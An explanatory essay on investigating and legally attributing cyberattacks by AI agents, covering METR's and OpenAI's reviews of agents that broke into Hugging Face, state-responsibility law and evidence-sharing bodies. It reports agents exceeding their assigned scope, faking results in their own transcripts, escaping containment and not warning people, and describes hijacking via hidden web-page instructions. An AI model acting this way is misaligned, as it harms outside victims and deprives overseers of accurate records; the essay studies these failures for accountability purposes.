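One reason to take the text seriously here is that it was often incriminating. One agent noted that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope", added that its task was impossible and that other agents were doing the same, and carried on. METR also found no sign that agents had doctored their reasoning to fool the scorer, which they seemed to assume would not read it. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought, which should give them less incentive to make the text look good.

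The records of the agents' actions were less reliable. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained results the agents had faked. In the most advanced version, the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. All the fakes METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out more convincing ones. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately received. METR did find faked results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, but OpenAI's statement comes from a discussion of training and may concern different records.

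An investigator should therefore compare an agent's transcript with records the agent could not reach. If the transcript shows a harmless command at 16:07 and the victim's log shows an intrusion then, the transcript is wrong. The transcripts METR examined gave no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them from moments when an agent had looked up the time. It checked this method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

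Messages on the board were also hard to attribute, because anyone who could write to it could use any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted to accidentally posting under another's name. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, but METR counted only 429 signed messages, a small part of the traffic.

Investigators can best use an agent's chain of thought as a lead. If an agent writes that it wants a file, then searches for it and stops when it learns the file isn't there, its behaviour supports what it wrote. The text is much weaker evidence when it is the only sign of a motive. It is weaker still as evidence that nobody gave an order, because the agent may never have seen the decision that set it to work.

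### Ruling out an order, a hijacking or a theft

A government or company that ordered an attack could falsely claim that its AI agent acted without instructions. Suppose investigators trace the changed pump settings at the water plant to an agent owned by a research company, which says the agent was only supposed to collect rainfall data. The investigators would have at least four other explanations to check.

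| Explanation | Records that would help to decide | What they showed for Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Uninstructed attack | The full instructions, and the step at which the target first appears | Agents turned to Hugging Face while looking for material about their test |
| Concealed instruction | Who started each run and edited its instructions, who sent it later messages, and how the model was trained | Nearly all the sampled messages came from agents, but the training was outside METR's scope |
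| Hijacked agent | Everything the agent read before it changed course, and the logins to its account | Messages from other agents drew many into the attack |
| Stolen model | Downloads of the model's parameters, and what the developer's computers were running during the attack | The attack matched tests on OpenAI's own computers |
| Badly specified task | The wording, the permitted targets, the network settings, and whether the task can be solved | The rules were clear, but some tasks seem to have been impossible |

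Theft of the model is the easiest of these possibilities to test when the developer cooperates. If the developer's computers were producing the agent's commands when they reached the plant, investigators don't need a stolen copy to explain the attack. If the commands look like the model's work but the developer has no record of a matching run, someone may have stolen the model. The developer may instead have deleted the record, so investigators should look for signs of a download before concluding that the model was stolen.

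To find a hijacking, investigators would look for the point where the agent's behaviour changed. The rainfall agent might have opened a web page containing hidden instructions to log in to the pump. A complete transcript would include those instructions, and the page's owner or the server's records might lead investigators to whoever wrote them. A stranger's login to the company's account would suggest a simpler kind of hijacking.

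Something similar happened at Hugging Face without an outsider. OpenAI lists messages between agents among the causes of the attack, because they led agents away from their assigned tasks. An investigator with only one of those agents' transcripts might have concluded that somebody had hijacked it. To see that the messages were part of an attack nobody ordered, the investigator would need to trace them to other agents in the same test.

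An attack that nobody ordered can still result from a badly specified task. A company that tells its agent to get a plant's rainfall readings "by any means" has not ordered a break-in, but its instruction could easily lead to one. Investigators should also ask whether the company knew that the task was impossible or had seen agents misbehave on it before, because the answers will matter in deciding who is legally responsible.

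A concealed human instruction is the hardest possibility to rule out, because one sentence could be enough. METR's sample of 100 messages makes it very unlikely that people wrote a large share of the messages on the board. But METR could not trace one of the 100, and the same share of the roughly 63,000 messages that were not parts of files would be about 630. Investigators can reduce this uncertainty by tracing the messages that mattered most. METR traced the search for Hugging Face credentials to an agent that was trying to get a restricted dataset.

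Someone could also secretly train a model to attack certain kinds of target by rewarding it for doing so, and no transcript of the attack would contain the order. OpenAI's review found that training had sometimes rewarded the main model for cheating and for probing systems beyond its task. That looks like carelessness rather than a plan to attack anyone, and neither report gives any reason to suspect such a plan. But the outside investigators did not examine the training, so the public has only OpenAI's account of it. If a military research institute gave a similar explanation after an attack on a rival's power grid, other governments would have good reason to ask for more evidence.

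### Delays in other cases

Hugging Face itself discovered and announced the break-in to its systems, which put pressure on whoever was responsible to come forward. Other victims have waited much longer for answers. An AI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026, but the Australian government did not hear about it until 10 September, 84 days later.

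Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests, some as early as April. One model made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

| Incident | Event | Discovery | Notification | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
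| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 13 July, by Hugging Face; cause found on 20 July by OpenAI | 20 July, by OpenAI | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI |
| OpenAI's internal server | From 26 June | 5 July, by OpenAI | 6 July, to the software's maker | August |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | – | 10 September | – |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | – | – | 30 July |

Meta and Google have also disclosed incidents during tests. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies and wants companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

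Evidence can be lost during a long delay. If the Medicare portal had kept its access logs for only 60 days, they would have been gone more than three weeks before the government knew to look. The developer's records might then be the only ones left, and nobody could check them against the victim's.

The agents are unlikely to shorten these delays by reporting one another. METR searched its transcripts and found between three and six agents that had thought about warning a person, but none of them did.

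Similar incidents involving the same company can also mislead investigators. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI said events involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing firm Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents had also used exposed Hugging Face accounts on 26 May, during unrelated work, but the company found no evidence of a link to the July attack. An analyst who grouped intrusions by target and tools might well have treated the May and July incidents as one campaign and inferred two months of planning.

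### No known physical damage

All of these incidents were intrusions into computer systems. No uninstructed AI attack with physical effects is on the public record. Claude tried to reach the industrial equipment at the Monterrey water utility but failed, and a person had started that intrusion.

The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring. Many small plants keep too few logs to recognise an agent, and their staff might blame a changed setting on a colleague or a contractor. An agent might also do physical damage by accident while looking for something else. On 4 July, OpenAI's agents were using an internal server as a message board and sent so much traffic through it that it stopped working, although they depended on it. Far less traffic could make an old PLC fail, and the pump it controls might fail too.

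## When a state is legally responsible

Suppose investigators establish that a hacking group based in a neighbouring country opened a drain valve at the water plant. This does not by itself make the neighbouring government legally responsible, because a state is not responsible for everything its residents do. The victim's lawyers also need to show a link that international law recognises between the group and the government.

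The usual list of such links is in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Lawyers call this text the Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but governments and courts rely on them. Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) accepts in *Case studies on the application of international law in cyberspace* that they reflect much of the customary law on attribution. Customary law comes from what states do and accept as binding. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* describes the Articles as an authoritative codification.

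A state is responsible under the Articles if the conduct counts as its own and breaches one of its international obligations. Whether there was a breach can be disputed too. Many governments think that remotely disabling another country's infrastructure can violate that country's sovereignty, but Britain doubts that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace.

### Conduct that counts as the state's

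Five of the Articles matter most for attacks on infrastructure.

| Article | Whose conduct counts | At the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Any state organ, whatever its rank or branch | A military intelligence unit opens the valve |
| 5 | A body that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, while it does so | A security firm with statutory power to run cyber operations opens it |
| 7 | An organ or Article 5 body that acts in its official capacity but exceeds its orders | A unit with orders only to watch the plant opens it |
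| 8 | People who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control | A criminal gang opens it because an officer told them to |
| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state acknowledges and adopts as its own | Activists open it, and the government takes over the operation |

A government cannot avoid Article 4 by leaving a secret unit off its official list of agencies, and it cannot avoid responsibility by showing that its officers disobeyed. In 1929 a French-Mexican commission held Mexico responsible for two army officers who had tried to extort money from a Frenchman, Caire, and then shot him. The officers had acted without authority, but they had used their status as officers and the means the army had given them.

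Praising an attack is not enough to make a state responsible for it under Article 11. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders approved the occupation and decided to continue it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that this decision turned the occupation into an act of the Iranian state. A minister who merely congratulates the activists who flooded a foreign town has probably not adopted their attack.

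Most of the difficult cases involve Article 8. In Lin's story about the Defense Department computer, Ivan complained over dinner that a facility was causing him problems. His complaint probably isn't an instruction. But if Sergey's group had worked with Ivan's agency for years, investigators would also have to ask how much control the agency had over it.

### Effective control and overall control

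International courts have answered that question differently. In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. In *Nicaragua* (1986) the ICJ held that this support did not make the contras' abuses American conduct. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. The United States was still responsible for its own support for the rebels.

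In *Tadić* (1999) the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a test of "overall control" for organised armed groups. A state has overall control if it pays and equips a group and also helps to plan and supervise its military operations, even if it does not direct each one.

To compare the tests, suppose a foreign intelligence agency pays a hacking group and gives it code for attacking PLCs. An officer attends the group's weekly meetings and helps plan a campaign against water plants abroad. The group itself chooses which plant to attack, and the officer first hears about the resulting flood on the news. The agency probably has overall control of the group, but it does not have effective control of this attack.

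Small changes to the facts give different results:

| What the agency did | Overall control | Effective control |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied only money and code | No | No |
| Also helped to plan and supervise the campaign | Probably | No |
| Also chose this plant and directed the attack | Yes | Yes |
| Directed the attack, but the group ignored an order to spare the chlorine pump | Yes | Probably |

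Even in the first row, the agency's country may have broken the law by supplying the code.

The ICJ rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility in its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, so a government that wants its case to hold up in court should try to prove effective control. Critics reply that requiring effective control lets states avoid responsibility by leaving the choice of targets to their hackers. But overall control could make a state responsible for an attack it never wanted. It is also hard to apply to hackers, because the test comes from *Tadić*, which concerned an armed force with a chain of command, while some hacking groups are just people who share a chat channel.

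### CyberAv3ngers, Muleshoe and DarkSide

CyberAv3ngers is a persona that the United States ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Its claims need checking, because in October 2023 it said it had hacked an Israeli power station, but the security firm Kaspersky found that the persona's evidence came from an older leak by another group.

The following month it did break into PLCs made by the Israeli company Unitronics. Many were exposed to the internet with a default password or no password. American agencies later counted at least 75 compromised devices, including 34 at US water and wastewater facilities. At Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, the attackers put an anti-Israel message on a pumping station's screen, and staff switched to manual control without interrupting the water supply. In 2024 researchers linked the persona to custom malware for industrial equipment and fuel pumps.

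The Guards are part of Iran's armed forces, so Article 4 applies if their own officers carried out the attacks. The US Treasury suggested they did in February 2024, when it sanctioned six officials of the Guards' cyber command and called the command responsible for attacks on critical infrastructure. Other American agencies described the attackers as "affiliated" with the Guards, which is not a legal category. If the attackers were outsiders, the United States would need evidence that Iran instructed or controlled them.

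The evidence was weaker in Muleshoe, Texas, where a water tank overflowed in January 2024. A persona called Cyber Army of Russia Reborn posted a video of someone changing settings on control screens. Mandiant found links between the persona and Sandworm, the group tied to Russia's GRU, but could not verify the claimed attack or say whether the GRU was behind it. Russia would be responsible if GRU officers carried out the attack under a false name, but probably not if activists carried it out and used the GRU only for publicity.

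An American indictment made public in December 2025 went further, alleging that the GRU had founded, funded and directed the persona. It also alleged that someone using a GRU-linked nickname had told the persona's leaders what kinds of victims to attack. If true, these allegations are good evidence of overall control. Effective control would still require evidence that the GRU directed the attack on Muleshoe, and instructions about kinds of victims don't show that it chose that town.

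DarkSide was a criminal business that leased ransomware to other criminals for a share of the proceeds. In May 2021 the ransomware infected the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which then shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States for about five days. The company paid a ransom of roughly $4.4 million. President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that the criminals were in Russia and Russia had some responsibility to deal with them. None of the five Articles would attribute the attack to Russia, so any Russian responsibility would have to come from what Russia failed to do.

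### A duty to stop attacks from one's territory

In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the ICJ held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Lawyers use the term "due diligence" for the duty to take reasonable steps against such harm.

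Governments disagree about whether this duty applies generally to cyberattacks. The Netherlands and Germany say it does, while the United States and Britain do not think states have accepted it as a binding rule.

Both sides can cite the voluntary norms that a UN group of government experts agreed in 2015. Under these norms, states should not knowingly let attackers use their territory, and should respond to appropriate requests for help when someone attacks another state's critical infrastructure. They should also not conduct or knowingly support unlawful cyber activity that intentionally damages such infrastructure. Britain argues that states would not have called the territory norm voluntary if it were already law. Supporters of a binding duty reply that a norm can repeat an older obligation without replacing it.

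Even a binding duty would not make Russia responsible for every criminal living there. The United States would have to show that Russia knew, or perhaps should have known, about DarkSide and failed to take steps it could reasonably have taken. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of another ransomware group, and an American official said one of them was behind the Colonial attack. The arrest suggests that Russia could find him when it wanted to, but not that it knew about the attack in advance.

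### Proof and publication

The Articles set no standard of proof, so a court has to supply one. The ICJ asks for more certainty when the accusation is graver, and has required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges as serious as genocide. There is no separate standard for cyberattacks.

The ICJ might not accept code shared between a wiper and a group's earlier malware as conclusive evidence of who carried out an attack. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), it considered a mine that an American warship hit in the Gulf in 1988. Divers had found other mines nearby with serial numbers matching those of known Iranian mines. The court called this evidence highly suggestive but not conclusive. A medium-confidence assessment might support a diplomatic protest, but it would probably not be enough to win a case about a serious attack on a power grid.

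Few such cases reach a court, so governments usually judge the evidence for themselves. Even if a government honestly misidentifies the attacker, its response may be illegal, although the same response would have been lawful against the real attacker.

International law does not generally require governments to publish their evidence, and Britain and the United States have both said so. The 2015 UN report says that states should substantiate accusations, but not that they must do so in public. It also says that the origin of an attack in a country's territory or computer networks may not be enough to attribute it to that state. A government that sues in the ICJ must show the judges its evidence, which may discourage governments from suing when their best evidence comes from spies.

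### What a victim may do in response

A victim state can always respond in unfriendly but lawful ways, such as expelling diplomats, without a finding of state responsibility. Such a finding also permits countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise breach the victim's obligations towards the responsible state.

Suppose the attackers still control the water plant through a server in the responsible state. The victim might disable that server remotely, even if doing so would normally violate the other state's sovereignty. The International Law Commission sets several limits:

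- The aim must be to make the responsible state stop or repair the damage, not to punish it.
- The victim must first demand that the state meet its obligations, then give notice and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights.
- The response must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible.
- It must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. Cutting off a city's drinking water in return would almost certainly be illegal.
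- It must end once the responsible state has complied. The victim must also suspend it if the attack has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can give a binding decision.

Force is lawful only in self-defence or with the UN Security Council's authority. Governments disagree about whether an uninjured ally may take countermeasures on the victim's behalf. Estonia has said that it may, France has said that it may not, and the Articles do not settle the question.

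Under these limits, the United States could not take countermeasures against Russia for DarkSide's attack simply because the criminals lived there. It would first need to show that Russia had breached an obligation of its own, and America's doubts about due diligence make that harder.

### Who runs the AI agent

The Articles were finished long before AI agents existed, but it is still fairly clear how they apply when an agent follows its instructions, and less clear when it exceeds them.

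| Who runs the agent | It follows its instructions | It goes beyond them |
|---|---|---|
| A private company acting for itself | Not the state's conduct | Not the state's conduct |
| A contractor with governmental authority | The state's, under Article 5 | Probably the state's, under Article 7 |
| An ordinary contractor carrying out a state's order | The state's, under Article 8 | Depends on the order and the state's control |
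| A military unit | The state's, under Article 4 | Probably the state's, under Articles 4 and 7 |
| A thief | The state's only if the thief works for it | The same |

OpenAI's agents fall in the first row. Nothing on the public record suggests that the American government told them to break into Hugging Face. The same is true of an alleged intrusion into Australian government websites. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), a lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from those sites in June 2026. Australia could complain to OpenAI, but it would struggle to show that the intrusion was an act of the American government.

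Australia might argue instead that the United States had failed to supervise the company. Just Security, an online law journal, says that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow people to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory, but this is uncertain because of the dispute about due diligence. Australia would also have to show what American officials knew. A warning that a particular test was out of control would be much stronger evidence than a general awareness that agents sometimes misbehave.

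An ordinary contractor is a harder case, because Article 7 does not apply to people whose conduct is attributable to the state only under Article 8. Suppose a ministry hires a firm to copy documents from a foreign water company, and the firm's agent shuts down a pump. If the ministry controlled the operation, the shutdown probably counts as the ministry's conduct, even if the agent ignored a particular instruction. If the ministry only ordered the copying, lawyers would ask whether the shutdown was incidental to the job or clearly went beyond it. Crashing the pump while searching for documents would be easier to attribute to the ministry than going on to attack a hospital.

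When an attack uses a stolen AI agent, investigators should focus on who stole it. A state whose military built the agent isn't responsible for a criminal's attack just because its software was involved. But the state might have breached a duty of its own if it knew about the theft and failed to warn likely victims.

### Does Article 7 cover a disobedient agent?

Suppose a military unit tells its AI agent to map a rival's water plant without changing anything. The agent starts a pump to find out what it does, and the tank overflows. If an officer had done this, Article 7 would make it the state's act. But the Article refers to organs, persons and entities, and an AI agent may be none of these.

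One way to avoid the problem is to treat the AI agent as equipment. The unit chose it, gave it access and set it running, so the overflow is the unit's conduct under Article 4, and Article 7 prevents the state from avoiding responsibility by citing the unit's orders. Another is to treat a fully autonomous system as if it were an agent of the state. Verfassungsblog (2024) reports that the legal scholar Paola Gaeta would attribute even such a system's conduct to the state, because a state actor deployed it.

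By contrast, as the article reads her, the scholar Boutin would not hold the state responsible when a fully autonomous system commits a violation beyond its mandate, because the causal link is too weak. Verfassungsblog calls her reliance on causation a fundamental error, arguing that causation is irrelevant to the law of state responsibility.

More recent writing treats causation as central. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes factual causation, where the harm would not have happened without the conduct, from legal causation, where the link is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. The unit's decision to launch the agent was clearly a factual cause. Legal causation might depend on whether similar agents had ignored such limits before.

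These positions partly concern different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Articles 4 and 7 do not require proof that the state foresaw what its organ would do. Once the conduct is the state's, causation matters because the state owes reparation only for injury that its wrongful act caused. Causation can also help decide whether there was a breach at all. The UN Charter's ban on the use of force, which International Law Blog discusses, presupposes a connection between what a state did and the harm that followed.

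One practical argument for applying Article 7 is much older than AI. In 1898 Spain's government argued that states must answer for their officials' unauthorised acts, because victims usually cannot prove whether an official was following orders. Victims of an attack by an AI agent have the same problem when its instructions are stored on a foreign army's computers. If Article 7 did not apply, a government could order an attack, delete the prompt and claim that the agent had acted against its instructions.

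The comparison with officials is imperfect, however. An officer's private acts are not acts of the state, but an AI agent has no private life, so everything it does on the unit's computers might count as official. That would be too broad if an outsider had hijacked the agent for his own purposes. Attribution would then depend on the hijacker's links to a state.

The case for holding the state responsible is stronger when an agent only exceeds its instructions, whichever reading of Article 7 is right. No international court has decided the point. A state could plead *force majeure*, arguing that an unforeseen event beyond its control made it impossible to meet its obligation. But that defence fails if the state helped to cause the situation or accepted the risk. Since the break-in at Hugging Face, an army would find it hard to call an escaped agent unforeseen.

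### California's case against OpenAI

A company can be liable under domestic law even when no state is responsible under international law. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had earlier said his company would not take legal action for the time being.

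California's claims concern OpenAI's own behaviour, so it does not need to show that anyone ordered the attack or that an AI agent can be a legal wrongdoer. Under the state's Unfair Competition Law, it alleges that OpenAI let agents access other people's systems without permission and misled the public about the safety of its testing. It also claims that the testing was a public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

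That second claim relies partly on harm that has not happened. In the suit, California warns of attacks on power grids, hospitals and emergency infrastructure, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The owner of a damaged water plant would have a more conventional claim, because it could show actual damage to its own property, such as a broken pump.

Foreseeability matters here too. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", as Lecher reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Bonta also says OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and missed signs that its agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Staff let the test continue after the alert on 27 June, which supports his argument.

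The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A problem that every lab knows about is easier to foresee, though OpenAI may be right to object to being singled out.

California wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, each defendant would owe only $200,000. The court could count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits, might well cost the company more. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

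The state is using general laws because there are few specific to AI. According to MLex (2026), Wilf-Townsend, a speaker at an August event on AI agents escaping containment, thought it made sense for states to base investigations on such flexible laws but said it would be a mistake to conclude that more specific AI laws were unnecessary.

If Australia accused the United States of failing to control dangerous AI testing, American officials could also cite California's suit as evidence that the authorities were dealing with the risk. Article 4 covers regional as well as national authorities, so the suit would count as American conduct.

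## Who holds the evidence and how it is pooled

A court or minister who wants to know why a utility's tank overflowed will find the records split among several organizations. The utility has the pump's operating history, a cloud company may have the server that sent the command, and an AI company may have the prompt that led to it. Each has reasons not to share its records, and some are good, such as protecting customers' privacy or an informant's safety.

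### Seven holders of evidence

The speeds below are rough and assume that the holder wants to help.

| Holder | Can see | Usually can't see | Speed of sharing | Interest that might colour its findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant operator | Equipment, settings and local logs | Anything outside its own network | Hours, if it kept logs | Would rather not admit to a weak password or a staff mistake |
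| OT security firm | Similar attacks on other clients | Plants that aren't clients, and who gave the orders | Days | Sells protection and gains publicity by being first |
| Network or cloud company | Traffic, rented servers and accounts | What happened inside the PLC | Minutes to search, days or weeks to name a customer | Wants to keep its customers' trust |
| Police | What a court lets them seize, and what witnesses tell them | Suspects and servers in hostile countries | Days to months | Want to save evidence for a trial |
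| Signals intelligence agency | Foreign communications and some attackers' networks | Most domestic systems | Hours within government, weeks or never in public | Protects its sources and works for a government with its own policy |
| AI developer | Prompts, outputs and accounts for its own models | Other companies' models, and the physical damage | Hours, once it knows what to look for | May be liable for the attack |
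| Independent evaluator | How a model behaves in tests, and whatever records a developer shares | Records that a developer withholds | Weeks | Needs developers' goodwill, and may have run the test that went wrong |

Plant operators are closest to the damage, but many are poorly equipped to investigate it. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) reports that about 45,000 American water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, and that many of them lack the money and staff for security. Bigger organisations can struggle too when the intruder may be an AI agent. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports that several American banks have said they can't tell whether an agent that reaches an account is rogue or working for the customer.

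An operational technology (OT) security firm can compare the affected plant with dozens of others, so it may know that a certain programmable logic controller fails in the same way without any tampering. The firm has a commercial interest in finding attacks, so its findings are more credible when it reports none, as when Dragos reported no breach of the OT at Monterrey.

AI developers can search their own records quickly but may not know that they should. OpenAI had the records of its agents' attack on Hugging Face from the start but took nine days to connect them with the victim. Independent evaluators such as METR and Redwood Research could then check OpenAI's account of the attack, but only with records that OpenAI gave them.

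### One report's route from the plant to an ally

Suppose the utility finds that someone has changed the program on its PLC, and that an unfamiliar internet address sent a command at 02:19. The manager calls the FBI. He also sends the address and the time to WaterISAC, the American water industry's information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). An ISAC is a membership organisation that shares warnings among companies in one industry. WaterISAC removes the plant's name and asks its other members whether they have seen the address, but a small utility that hasn't joined may never receive the question.

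The report then goes to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), America's civilian cyber-defence agency. CISA can compare it with reports from hospitals, pipelines and government offices, which the water industry's centre may not see. A contractor's mistake could explain one altered PLC, but it is a poor explanation when many providers report incidents. By 30 July 2026, the FBI had received reports of attacks from 27 water providers in at least seven states, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

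Next, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, searches for the address. It might find that foreign officers discussed the same server a week earlier. This may be the best evidence in the case, but the manager has no security clearance and will probably never hear about it. Intelligence agencies often put a "tear line" in a secret report and, below it, a version that leaves out the source. The manager's version might only tell him to block the address.

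Allies may have seen the same attackers. The American response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against American telecommunications companies, led to information-sharing with 80 other countries that the attackers had targeted, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026).

One clue can look like three when a plant, CISA and an ally all report it, because CISA and the ally may both be repeating the same line from the plant's firewall log. Each report should therefore cite the original source of its evidence.

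### The American, British and European arrangements

The EU sets common reporting rules, but its members run their own response teams. The table uses Poland as the example.

| | United States | Britain | EU, in Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a utility reports | The FBI or CISA, and its ISAC if it has joined one | Its industry's regulator, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) for help | A national response team |
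| Legal deadline | 72 hours under a 2022 law, once CISA's rule applies | 72 hours for large operators | A warning in 24 hours, a fuller report in 72 and a final one within a month |
| Link to intelligence | CISA and the NSA are separate agencies | The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | CERT Polska belongs to a research institute, and the security service and defence ministry have their own teams |

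Operators must state in the EU's 24-hour warning, where applicable, whether they suspect a malicious act, so they have to consider the first question of attribution almost at once. A report is useful even when the operator is wrong about the cause. The smaller Polish heating plant blamed its contractor's engineers, but it still reported the stoppage, and CERT Polska connected it with the other attacks.

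The NCSC is part of the British agency that collects intercepts, so it can easily compare them with a victim's logs. Outsiders may find it harder to tell which of its conclusions come from evidence they could examine. CERT Polska, by contrast, published much of its technical evidence, but readers can't assume that it saw what Polish intelligence knew. A British bill introduced in November 2025 proposed requiring a first notice within 24 hours, as the EU does.

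The American system has had legal and staffing problems. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for its reporting rule. Companies that share warnings voluntarily have relied on a 2015 law that protects them from some lawsuits, gives them an antitrust exemption and preserves attorney-client privilege. Wiley Rein reports that Congress renewed the law in February 2026, but only until 30 September.

CISA also lost roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, in the early months of Trump's second term. It has since added more than 200 and expects over 400 more, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. Even if they all join, CISA will have replaced only about 600 of the people it lost, and the new recruits will not know the utilities as well as their predecessors did.

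### The Cyber Safety Review Board and its possible successors

The United States used to have a body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, that reviewed major incidents as a whole. The board grew out of a 2021 executive order and was modeled on air-crash investigators, with members drawn from government and companies. It had no subpoena power, so it depended on companies' cooperation.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board's 2024 report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's e-mail service shows that the board could help correct the public record. In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation of how the intruders obtained a key to customers' accounts. Microsoft told the board that November that the explanation was inaccurate, but corrected the public version only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

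The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025. They were investigating Salt Typhoon at the time (Puri 2026, *US Hacked After Trump Fires Cyber Security Board*). Murray called the decision to dismiss them risky in *Trump has fired a major cyber security investigations body*.

Two bills would create a replacement. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, proposed a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). On 18 November, a Republican and a Democrat in the House introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act (Infosecurity Magazine, *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*).

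| | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Position in government | A federal board that coordinates with the commerce secretary | Inside CISA |
| Members | Five, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, with at most three from one party | Rules on membership and conflicts of interest |
| What it would examine | Attacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, and near misses | Major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI |
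| Access to evidence | Subpoenas for witnesses | Rules on access to information |
| Legal blame | None | None |

Witnesses may speak more freely to a board that can't assign legal blame. Such a board could establish what an AI agent did and who instructed it, but a court or government would still have to decide who was legally responsible.

Markey's board looks better suited to investigating a developer that doesn't want to cooperate. A board inside CISA could easily draw on the agency's engineers, but it would be in an awkward position if CISA had ignored an early warning. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* notes that the ROOT CAUSE Act would also require a majority of the board's members to vote for an investigation before it could begin. That requirement could prevent frivolous inquiries, but it could also prevent embarrassing ones.

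### How AI developers take part

Most of what the public knows about attackers' use of commercial AI models comes from the developers' threat reports. These reports can describe techniques that no victim would see, but the developer picks the cases and rarely publishes enough for others to check them. A utility that has been attacked also can't search the reports for its attacker's prompts.

Developers can also warn one another. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses particular to advanced AI. This could help with an attacker who spreads requests across several companies' models, since no single developer sees them all. But the forum has no official powers, and its members share an interest in avoiding blame.

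The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security, to pass warnings about AI security between developers and infrastructure companies. Mittelsteadt and colleagues still described the centre as a proposal in 2026. They suggest a broader Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange that would combine signals from AI companies and cloud platforms, because existing centres mostly serve one industry or country.

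They also recommend studying whether a system like CRISP could detect AI agents. CRISP is an American programme in which electricity companies put sensors on their networks and government analysts compare the data with secret intelligence. This avoids part of the clearance problem, because companies send data and receive warnings without seeing the intelligence.

Government AI institutes have evidence of what models can do. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models, mostly with the developers' voluntary cooperation. These tests can help investigators judge whether a model could have broken into the plant without human help. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that in April 2026 the British institute found that two models could complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion unaided, though the networks were small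 and weakly defended. Investigators would still need developer logs to establish what a model did for a particular customer.

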